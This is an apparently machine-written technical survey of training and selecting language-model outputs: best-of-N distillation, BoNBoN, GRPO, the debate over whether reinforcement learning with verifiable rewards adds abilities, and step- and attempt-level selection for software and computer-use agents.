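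Training a separate model for each group fails when groups overlap, because a user in several groups can receive only one answer. Training one for every combination of groups could require 1,024 models for ten groups. Brodkey and colleagues' method learns a single policy from one comparison per user. With enough data, its distortion is at most D in every group at once, measured against the best fixed distribution for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of users.

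Distortion in a group approaches 1 if nearly everyone in the group has the same favourite answer and the KL limit allows the model to give that answer every time. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no method can improve on D in the worst case if group membership is unrelated to people's preferences.

They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person and measuring utility with held-out ratings. Its average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without group information. Simulated comparisons cannot show whether people's real choices follow the logistic curve, as every distortion bound above assumes.

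## Training a model on the best of its own samples

Best-of-16 generates sixteen answers to every question and discards fifteen of them. A developer can instead generate the extra answers only during training, and adjust the model so that a single answer resembles what a selector would have picked.

### Fine-tuning on the winners

The simplest method is to draw N answers to each training prompt, keep the one the selector picks, and train the model to make the kept answers more likely. The loss is the average of −log π(chosen), where π(chosen) is the new model's probability of the kept answer. An early version, STaR (2022), had a model write out its reasoning and then fine-tuned it on the attempts that succeeded. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists STaR among the forerunners of today's reasoning models.

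With unlimited data, this loss is lowest when a single draw from the new model has the same distribution as best-of-N. The developer can then repeat the process with the new model. If there are no ties, the winner of best-of-8 ranks below u with probability u^8, because all eight draws must rank below u. If the new model imitates best-of-8 perfectly, eight of its draws all rank below u with probability (u^8)^8 = u^64. Two rounds of best-of-8 therefore produce the same distribution as best-of-64, with 16 samples per prompt instead of 64. They also carry the same risk of overoptimisation as best-of-64, even though the selector never chose among more than eight answers.

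A model may learn slowly when trained only on its best answers. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the best of eight answers to each prompt and saw only a marginal improvement.

### Imitating best-of-N with BoNBoN

Because best-of-N comes so close to the highest win rate possible at its KL divergence, it is a good target for training. Gui and colleagues prove that the best possible distribution is

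π(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(c · u)

where p(y) is the original probability of answer y, u is its rank, and c controls the strength of selection. Reward-based training has the same formula with the score in place of the rank. The win rate and the divergence both depend only on c:

win rate = ((c − 1)e^c + 1) / (c(e^c − 1))

KL = ((c − 1)e^c + 1) / (e^c − 1) − log((e^c − 1)/c)

Best-of-2 has a win rate of 66.7% and a divergence of 0.193 nats. The highest win rate possible at that divergence is 67.6%, reached with c ≈ 2.29. For best-of-8, the difference is less than 0.1 percentage points.

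To imitate best-of-N, Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, trains on the worst answer in each set as well as the best. Best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability by N · u^(N−1), so it raises the log-ratio between the best and worst answers by (N − 1)(log u_best − log u_worst). The average of log u is −1/N for the best answer and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) for the worst. The average increase is therefore

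(N − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1))

For N = 8 this is 18.15 nats, which means the ratio between the two probabilities grows about 76-million-fold. Part of the BoNBoN loss is the squared distance from this target:

(log[π(best)/π(worst)] − log[p(best)/p(worst)] − 18.15)²

Unlike the DPO loss, this loss stops widening the gap once the gap reaches the target. But as with DPO, both answers can become less likely. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long answers. BoNBoN prevents this by adding the fine-tuning loss on the best answer, which keeps that answer's probability high.

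In tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue and summarisation, BoNBoN achieved high win rates with little change in answer length. Models trained to a comparable win rate with DPO or a related method could write answers nearly twice as long. The same reward model ranked the training answers and graded the results, so the tests show that the model learned to write answers that the reward model favours, but they don't show whether people would prefer them.

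### Scoring each answer against its group

BoNBoN draws all its training answers from the original model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, draws new ones from the current model as training proceeds:

1. Draw a group of G answers to a prompt.
2. Give each answer a reward r. With a checker, r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Calculate each answer's advantage, (r − m)/s, where m is the mean reward of the group and s is its standard deviation.
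4. Make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose one answer out of eight is correct. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.875/0.331 = +2.65, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.125/0.331 = −0.38.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
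|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | n/a |

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores each answer against the others in its group, so a rare success or a rare failure has a strong effect on training. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), instead trains a second network to estimate how good an answer should be.

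If all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The probability that a group contains both kinds is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

where p is the chance that a single answer is correct. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, uses this factor in a theory of such training. With p = 0.01 and groups of eight, 92% of groups contain no correct answer. Even with groups of 64, the figure is 53%. At p = 0.99, 92% of groups of eight contain no wrong answer, so most of the learning comes from problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't.

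*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard training cannot extend what a model can solve, because the problems that most require new reasoning provide no reward. To fix this, it proposes a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems.

### Does this training add abilities?

When a checker provides the rewards, researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It raises accuracy on the first attempt, but researchers disagree about whether the model learns to solve new problems or only becomes more likely to give correct answers that it could already produce. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this by comparing the coverage of models before and after training. If training teaches a model to solve new problems, the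 trained model should still have higher coverage when both models get hundreds of attempts.

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Other researchers had already trained versions of these with GRPO. Yue and colleagues gave the original and trained versions of each model the same prompts and sampling settings, and drew up to 1,024 answers per problem on six benchmarks. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts. Tests on programming and visual problems gave similar results.

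In the researchers' training runs, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while coverage with 256 attempts steadily fell. Six different training algorithms gave similar results. On new problems from the same source, each trained model's single-attempt accuracy was 43 to 44 points below the original model's coverage with 256 attempts. Using groups of 32 answers instead of eight helped slightly but did not remove the crossover.

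Lucky guesses could inflate the coverage of the original models. To test this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems with the original model and 23 of 25 with the trained model. They also found that the original model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, as expected if training only shifts probability among answers the original model could already produce. This second check covered just two problems, with 16 answers from each model, so it is much weaker evidence than the coverage curves.

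By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, rather than on its own samples, had higher coverage than its original version at every number of attempts.

### Why a gain on average can cost some problems

Liu's theory explains how training can raise accuracy and lower coverage at once. It treats a model as a mixture of solution strategies and assumes that the mixture is the same for every problem. If strategy j starts with probability w(j) and solves an average share f(j) of the problems, its probability after training for a time τ is proportional to

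w(j) · exp(τ · f(j))

Suppose strategy A always solves 80% of the problems, strategy B always solves the other 20%, and the model starts by using each half the time. With τ = 5, training raises A's probability to 95.3% and lowers B's to 4.7%. The table shows the effect on coverage.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 77.2% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 81.7% |
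| 3 | 87.5% | 82.7% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 86.4% |

Liu proves that if every strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any increase in average accuracy must lower the success rate on at least one problem. But if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, the model can switch to it without lowering its success rate on any of them. Even when the success rate does fall on some problems, the curves don't have to cross, because the losses may not affect the hardest problems.

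The shared mixture is a strong assumption, because a real model can use algebra on one problem and geometry on another. Liu also proves that if the model could adjust its strategies separately for each problem, this kind of training would never lower any success rate. So how much training on one problem affects the others has to be measured. The theory starts with a fixed list of strategies and only changes their probabilities, so it cannot show that training never creates new abilities.

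### Replies and newer evidence

ProRL, a 2025 paper on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, argues that reinforcement learning does extend what a model can solve if training lasts longer and covers a wider range of tasks. Others object to using coverage as the measure, because it counts a correct final answer even when the reasoning is wrong and so could miss any improvement in the reasoning.

Another approach is to train for coverage directly, by rewarding a whole group of k answers if at least one is correct. If p is the chance that a single answer is correct, a small increase in p raises coverage by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. With k = 8, this factor is 7.5 at p = 0.01 but only 0.06 at p = 0.5, so training concentrates on hard problems and puts little weight on those the model already solves fairly reliably. The model must still produce an occasional correct answer to learn from.

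In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) questions whether the published crossovers are statistically sound. Coverage estimates for neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers, so separate error bars cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang calculates a confidence band for the difference between the curves over the whole range of k, and counts a crossover only if the band is entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k.

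Only one of nine public models, tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, met this standard. It did so narrowly, and no longer met it after a correction for the number of models tested. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models as evidence. The tests could easily miss small losses, so the crossovers may still have been real. In simulations with 1,000 problems, the test detected a loss as small as ProRL's appeared to be only 21% of the time.

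Token limits also affect the comparison, because an unfinished answer counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the original version of a model called DeepScaleR left 31% of its answers unfinished, compared with 12% after training, and the curves did not cross. On the same problems, the curves crossed with a limit of 16,000 tokens but did not meet Yang's standard. They met it with a limit of 32,000.

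Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens and 128 answers per problem. The table shows how coverage changed from the original model to the trained one.

| Trained model | Change with 1 attempt | Change with 128 attempts | Supported crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | yes |
| ProRL, 1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | yes |
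| AceReason, 7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | no |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | no |

ProRL's longer training therefore did not prevent a crossover on competition mathematics, though these problems don't test its claim about other kinds of tasks. The results for the two larger models show that a crossover does not always occur.

The losses came from a small number of problems. DeepScaleR and ProRL each failed in all 128 attempts on 33 problems that the original model had solved at least once. DeepScaleR also solved 12 problems that the original model had not, and ProRL solved 11. On two problems, the original model was right in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL was right in 105 attempts on one and in none on the other. On the 33 lost problems, both models usually finished their answers, and more than half of those answers gave the same wrong result.

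Yang also gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution to each of nine problems it had persistently failed. ProRL reached the right answer only 17% of the time when given the first 4,096 tokens.

These results do not settle the dispute. The trained models solved some problems that the original model failed in 128 attempts, but the original might have solved them with more attempts. Plain sampling gives every possible answer some probability, so even random text would eventually include a correct solution. A claim that training adds abilities can therefore be tested only for a stated number of attempts. For a user who gets one answer, raising the success rate from 11% to 82% is a large practical improvement whether or not the ability is new.

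To isolate the effect of the training method, Yang trained several versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested them on 3,000 new problems. On the hardest 700, each model made up to 4,096 attempts per problem. All four GRPO versions fell behind the original model at around 200 attempts and solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than it did by 4,096. Only the version trained with groups of eight met the standard for a crossover, and at 4,096 attempts the confidence bands for all four versions' differences from the original included zero.

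A version fine-tuned on written solutions stayed ahead throughout and ended up solving 24 more problems than the original. But with one attempt it gained only 12 points, while GRPO with groups of eight gained 23. The solutions were reference answers, not the model's own samples, so the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning on selected samples would preserve coverage.

### A narrower candidate set

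In the same experiment, GRPO reduced the variety of answers. Over 256 attempts, the original model gave an average of 18.2 different final answers per problem, while the GRPO versions gave 4.0 to 4.4. The most common answer's share rose from 51% to between 83% and 85%. Fine-tuning on reference solutions left more variety, with an average of 8.6 different answers and a 69% share for the most common one.

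Later selection can achieve less when a model's samples repeat the same answer more often. If 84% of samples give the same answer, a single sample matches the result of a majority vote over many samples 84% of the time. In best-of-N, most extra samples repeat an answer already in the set, so the selector has fewer alternatives. If the repeated answer is wrong, even an improved selector may have no better answer to choose.

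A lower success rate on hard problems also affects the next round of training. Suppose the rate on one problem falls from 1% to 0.01%. According to Yang, the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts then drops from 92% to 2.5%. In a group of eight, it drops from 7.7% to 0.08%, so GRPO will almost never have the correct answer it needs to reverse the decline.

Raising the sampling temperature recovers only part of the lost coverage. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output had the same entropy as the original model's. Coverage improved slightly but stayed below the original model's.

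A developer with a reliable checker could also draw some answers from the original model. In the example with strategies A and B, two draws from the original model solve 75% of the problems, and two from the trained model solve 82%. One draw from each model solves 89%, because the trained model is nearly certain to solve the common type of problem and the original still has an even chance on the rare type.

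### Asking for more variety

Verbalized Sampling is a prompting method from 2025 in which the user asks the model for several answers in a single reply, with a probability for each. For example, the user might request five openings for a story instead of one. The earlier answers are in the model's context as it writes the next one, so it can avoid repeating them, which is not possible with separate draws. The answers are therefore not independent, and neither the coverage formula nor the best-of-N formulas apply. The model generates the stated probabilities as text, and they may not match how often it would write each answer in separate draws.

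The Best-of-K sampler, Ji and colleagues' own decoding rule, applies the coverage formula to each token, with q(v), the probability of token v, in place of p. The sampler chooses q to maximise

Σ q(v) · s(v) − λ · KL(q, p) + b · Σ w(v) · (1 − (1 − q(v))^K)

Here s(v) is the model's score for the token, p is the model's own distribution, and w(v) is the importance of including the token. The number b sets the size of the coverage reward, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from p. The coverage reward favours tokens that are still unlikely to appear. With K = 4, a small increase in a token's probability raises coverage by 3.4 times that increase if the token is at 5%, but by only 0.1 times if it is at 70%.

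No simple formula gives the best q, so the sampler starts from p and improves it in a few steps. At each step, it multiplies every token's probability by an exponential factor, which is larger for tokens that would improve the total more, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Five steps per token increased the average running time on MATH500 from 15.8 to 16.9 seconds.

The sampler's large accuracy gain on MATH500 at temperature 0.9 may have little to do with coverage. The first term in the formula favours high-scoring tokens, so it acts like a lower temperature. With no coverage reward and λ = 0.1, one of the settings tested, the exact solution would be the same as sampling at a temperature of about 0.09. The sampler's five steps may not reach that solution, but ordinary sampling at temperature 0.1 scored 72.2%, about the same as the new sampler's 71.6% at 0.9. Ji and colleagues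 report accuracy, not coverage over K answers, so their results don't show whether the sampler produces a better set of candidates. The sampler's objective also measures coverage over tokens at a single position, and two different tokens can still lead to the same final answer.

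## Agents that choose among sampled actions and whole attempts

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task one action at a time, such as running a command, editing a file or clicking a button. It sees the result of each action before writing the next. Developers can combine agents with repeated sampling in two ways. In step-level selection, the agent proposes several next actions, a selector picks one, and the agent carries out only that one. In attempt-level selection, the agent carries out the whole task several times and the selector keeps one result.

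### Small gains over fifty steps

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. If each step is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, one attempt succeeds with probability 0.98^50, or 36%. A selector that halves the error rate at every step raises this to 61%. With four separate attempts, at least one succeeds 84% of the time, but a selector still has to identify a successful one.

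| Success rate per step | One attempt | One attempt with half as many errors per step | At least one success in four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7.7% | 2.0% |
| 98% | 36% | 61% | 84% |
| 99% | 61% | 78% | 98% |

If the steps are unreliable, whole attempts almost never succeed, so choosing among four of them helps little. But if a single attempt often succeeds, making several attempts can help more than modestly improving each step.

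Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so the table exaggerates how fast errors compound. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure called advantage, which allows for repairs. An action's advantage is the chance of finishing the task after that action, minus the chance after the agent's average action at that point, assuming the agent then continues without a selector. Step-level selection doesn't lower the overall success rate if the chosen actions have an average advantage of at least zero in the situations the agent reaches. Advantages add up across steps, so an average advantage of 0.2 percentage points over 50 steps raises the success rate by 10 points.

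Guaranteeing success is much harder. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* proves that the chance of failing a task is at most the number of steps times the highest chance of a bad choice at any step. A guarantee of 90% over 50 steps therefore allows bad choices at most 0.2% of the time. To get there, a judge can compare each pair of proposed actions r times and go by the majority. With k proposals and a judge that prefers the better action with probability 1/2 + σ, the chance of a selection error is at most

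k² · e^(−2rσ²)

With four proposals and a judge that is right 60% of the time, this bound requires 485 votes per pair to keep selection errors below 0.1%. If the judge is right 80% of the time, 55 votes are enough. The bound assumes that repeated votes are independent, but judges tend to repeat their mistakes.

*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev et al., 2025) tested selection among sampled actions and among whole attempts on 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The selector was a model that predicted the chance of success and had been trained on earlier attempts. An agent that stopped without submitting a fix started again, up to ten times.

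| Method | Agent based on Qwen2.5-72B | Agent based on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| Step-level selection | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Best of five attempts | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Step-level selection and best of five attempts | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Best of ten attempts | 37.6% | n/a |
| Step-level selection and best of ten attempts | 44.1% | n/a |

The two methods worked better together than either did alone. With only 50 issues, though, one issue is worth two percentage points.

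Bhandari and colleagues used general-purpose language models, without special training, to select among proposed actions at each step of 89 command-line tasks. With four proposals per step, the success rate of K2-Horizon, a large model, rose from 73.3% to 77.9%, and with eight it was 76.7%. A smaller Qwen model improved from 47.5% to 52.8% with four proposals and 55.2% with eight. Two proposals made almost no difference. The selectors favoured actions that edited files or ran tests over actions that only read files, and the agents needed 40% to 50% fewer steps. But generating and judging the extra proposals multiplied the number of tokens by 3.6 to 8.7.

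Both selectors were also stronger than the agents they guided. One, Kimi-K3, solved about 88% of the same tasks by itself in public tests with different agent software, so a developer with access to it would probably do better to give it the task directly. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) aims to reduce the computation used in step-level selection by scoring the agent's first proposal and generating alternatives only when they seem worthwhile.

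### Actions that cannot be undone

Choosing among whole attempts requires a separate copy of the environment for each attempt. All the copies must start in the same state, and the developer must be able to discard those used by rejected attempts. Otherwise, an agent that makes ten attempts to pay a bill may pay it ten times, and keeping the best attempt doesn't cancel the other nine payments.

Benchmarks provide such copies as virtual machines. Bhandari and colleagues point out that an agent working on a user's own computer usually has only one environment. Even separate virtual machines do not fully isolate attempts, which can still share an email account or a shopping cart.

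*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what the agent has in its context from what it has changed in the world. A developer can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but can restore the world only if the agent's actions can be undone. Reading a file changes nothing, and some changes can be reversed exactly. Others have no remedy, or one that takes too many resources.

Some search methods go back to the middle of an attempt and try another action from there, which requires saved copies of intermediate states. Zainullina and colleagues explain that this is difficult even in a software container, an isolated environment for running programs, because tools for saving a running container do not reliably preserve shared memory or the links between processes. Repeating all the earlier actions in a new container is slow, and timing differences can lead to a different state. On websites,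 *WebOperator* (2025) repeats the actions in a second browser tab and switches to it only if every page matches a saved snapshot. *Returning to Development States* (2026) studies when saving a coding agent's complete environment is more useful than saving only its text or code.

Step-level selection needs no copies of the environment because the selector chooses each action before the agent takes it. The agent makes one payment instead of ten, but the selector has to judge that payment without seeing its result, and a wrong payment can't be undone. A developer could also combine the methods by running several attempts in copies, stopping each before its first irreversible action, and letting only the chosen attempt continue.

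### Planning over sampled actions

A step-level selector chooses from only a few of the actions an agent could take. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) describes how to plan with such a sample while still approximating a search over all actions. The method builds on MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to predict the consequences of its actions and then searches a tree of possible futures. The search takes place inside the learned model, so the program can evaluate a disastrous action without carrying it out.

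MuZero considers every possible action at each point in its search tree. This is feasible in Go, which has at most 362 actions per turn. But one simulated human body has 21 separate controls, which allow about 560 quadrillion combinations if each has seven settings. Sampled MuZero, a newer version, instead draws K actions at each point, usually from its current policy, the probabilities it has learned to give each action.

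Sampling from the policy can distort the search. Suppose the policy gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and all three are equally good. Planning should leave these probabilities unchanged. But if the program draws two actions and weights them by their policy probabilities, A's higher probability is counted twice, first in the draw and again in the weighting. On average, A ends up with 70%, B with 26% and C with 4%.

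Hubert and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the sampling probability. If π(a) is the policy's probability for action a, β(a) the probability of sampling it, and n(a) the number of times it appears among the K samples, its corrected weight is proportional to

w(a) = (n(a)/K) · π(a)/β(a)

In the example, β equals π, so each action's weight is its share of the draws. The averages are then 60%, 30% and 10%, as they should be. The search repeatedly explores the action with the highest value of

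Q(a) + c · w(a) · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to a)

where Q(a) is the average outcome found so far and c controls how much the search explores. The program then picks its real action with probabilities proportional to the visits, and trains its policy to match them.

As the number of sampled actions K grows, the corrected method's result approaches the result of searching over all actions, with a typical error proportional to 1/√K. In ordinary best-of-N, by contrast, drawing more samples also strengthens the preference for high scores. If the planning rule multiplies each action's policy probability by exp(value/τ) and the samples come from the policy, the corrected method is soft best-of-N with the estimated value as the score.

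The table shows how performance depended on the number of samples.

| Task | Possible actions | Samples tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 362 | 15 to 100 | Improved with more samples, and came close to full search at 50 |
| Ms. Pacman | 18 | 2 and more | Learned poorly with 2, but quickly approached full search from 3 |
| Running with a simulated human body | 21 continuous controls | 3 to 40 | Learned well with 3, and gained nothing beyond 10 |

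Hubert and colleagues trained only one program per setting for Go and Ms. Pacman, so small differences in those results mean little. They trained six per setting for the running task. In a separate test on that task, the correction helped more with five samples than with twenty.

These results may not apply to language agents. Sampled MuZero trains its policy on the output of each search, so its later samples contain better actions. An agent built on a fixed language model keeps sampling from the same distribution, and its selector usually has no learned model of the environment for testing the actions.

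### Comparing attempts at computer tasks

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, applied attempt-level selection to agents that operate a desktop computer. They later renamed their method Behavior Judge, but *Surfer 2* (2025) describes it under its original name, Behavior Best-of-N. One attempt can produce a hundred screenshots, so the method first condenses each attempt into a short account:

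1. Run N attempts in separate virtual machines.
2. For each action, give a model that can read images the screenshots from before and after. For mouse actions, mark the pointer's position and enlarge the area around it. The model writes down what changed.
3. Combine these notes with the first and last screenshots.
4. Show all N accounts to a judge in one prompt and keep the attempt it picks.

The main test used 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer use. The table shows success rates with N = 10.

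| Models making the attempts | Single attempt | Chosen from ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 49.8% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | 62.6% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, five attempts each | n/a | 72.6% |

The best result is slightly above the human score of 72.36%, but it took ten attempts at every task. With GPT-5, each attempt cost $0.72 on average.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also changed parts of the method, using ten attempts by GPT-5 Mini. Success was 60.2% when the judge saw the accounts of what changed, 56.8% with a caption for each screenshot, 56.0% with screenshots alone and 55.0% with a brief summary of each attempt. Scoring each attempt separately gave 50.4%, hardly better than a single attempt. In another test, with two to five attempts, judging them all in one prompt beat a tournament of pairwise comparisons by 0.9 to 4.4 points.

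On 159 tasks, some of the ten GPT-5 attempts succeeded and others failed. OSWorld's automatic scripts marked the judge's choice as wrong on 21.6% of these tasks. Based on the overall results, a random choice would have been wrong on about 38%. The researchers reviewed the 35 choices marked wrong and found that most were acceptable, which lowered the judge's error rate to 7.2%. They did not review the choices marked correct, so the true rate could be higher.

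Of the twelve remaining errors, eight came from false statements in the accounts, such as one that missed the minus sign in "−17". In the other four, the agent had overwritten correct changes made by its own code. The judge preferred these attempts because their accounts described more activity.

More varied attempts did not always give better results. With four attempts per task, a mixture of four models solved 80.5% of tasks at least once, but the attempts the judge chose succeeded on 68.4%. A mixture of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 solved slightly fewer tasks at least once, 79.1%, but the judge's choices succeeded on more of them, 71.6%.

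Newer tests are harder. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 longer tasks, some of which change while the agent is working. In June 2026, the best system tested, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of them and scored 54.8% with partial credit. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) cites an August release of the benchmark, so the June figures may no longer be the best.

### Picking one patch from several

In SWE-bench Verified, a software agent submits a patch, a set of changes to a program's code, and the benchmark runs hidden tests to decide whether the patch is correct. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* reports that GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of the issues with one attempt, and that eight attempts included a correct patch for 79.0%. A selector that first rejected bad patches and then compared the rest reached 76.4%, or 78% of the possible gain over a single attempt.

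Other selectors do much worse. When the same researchers used patches from Qwen3.6-27B, the judge preferred the correct patch in only 54% of comparisons with a wrong one, and selection recovered 24% of the possible gain. Giving the judge more information about the surrounding code raised these figures to 59% and 40%. Iyengar found that a patch checker was worse at separating correct from wrong patches for the same issue than across different issues, a pattern Landesberg's audit also found in chat judges.

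Many systems choose by agreement among the sampled patches. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes one that removes superficial differences between patches and then takes a vote, and another that picks the patch most similar to the rest. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) compares the model's internal activity as it processes each of four patches, and submits the one that agrees most with the others.

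Agreement among attempts doesn't help if they all misread the task in the same way. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old customer records, meaning those of closed accounts, but all eight attempts remove records created before a certain date. The patches agree, and any tests the agent writes will probably be based on the same misreading, so the patches will pass them.

Benchmark results rarely show how often this happens. GPT-5.4 nano produced no correct patch in eight attempts for 21% of issues, but the attempts may have failed for different reasons. In *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), 115 of 126 unresolved issues had a patch that applied cleanly but did not fix the problem. This rules out formatting errors as the main cause, but not ordinary coding mistakes. In Bhandari and colleagues' tests, K2-Horizon was less likely to run out of context with step-level selection, but it still submitted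 wrong solutions in about 20% of attempts.

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) describes a closer case, an issue in which polynomial division gave a wrong answer. The agent OpenHands reasoned much like another agent that failed, and attributed the bug to how one function handled symbols. Its patch passed the agent's own tests but failed the hidden test for division. Because these were two different agents, the case does not show that repeated attempts by one agent would make the same mistake.

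A third agent, SWE-agent, identified the type of division as the likely cause instead and fixed the problem. It also solved 71 issues in SWE-bench Verified that no other agent in the comparison solved. Adding a different agent may therefore help when more attempts by the same agent would not. If the request is ambiguous, the agent may need to ask the user what they meant.
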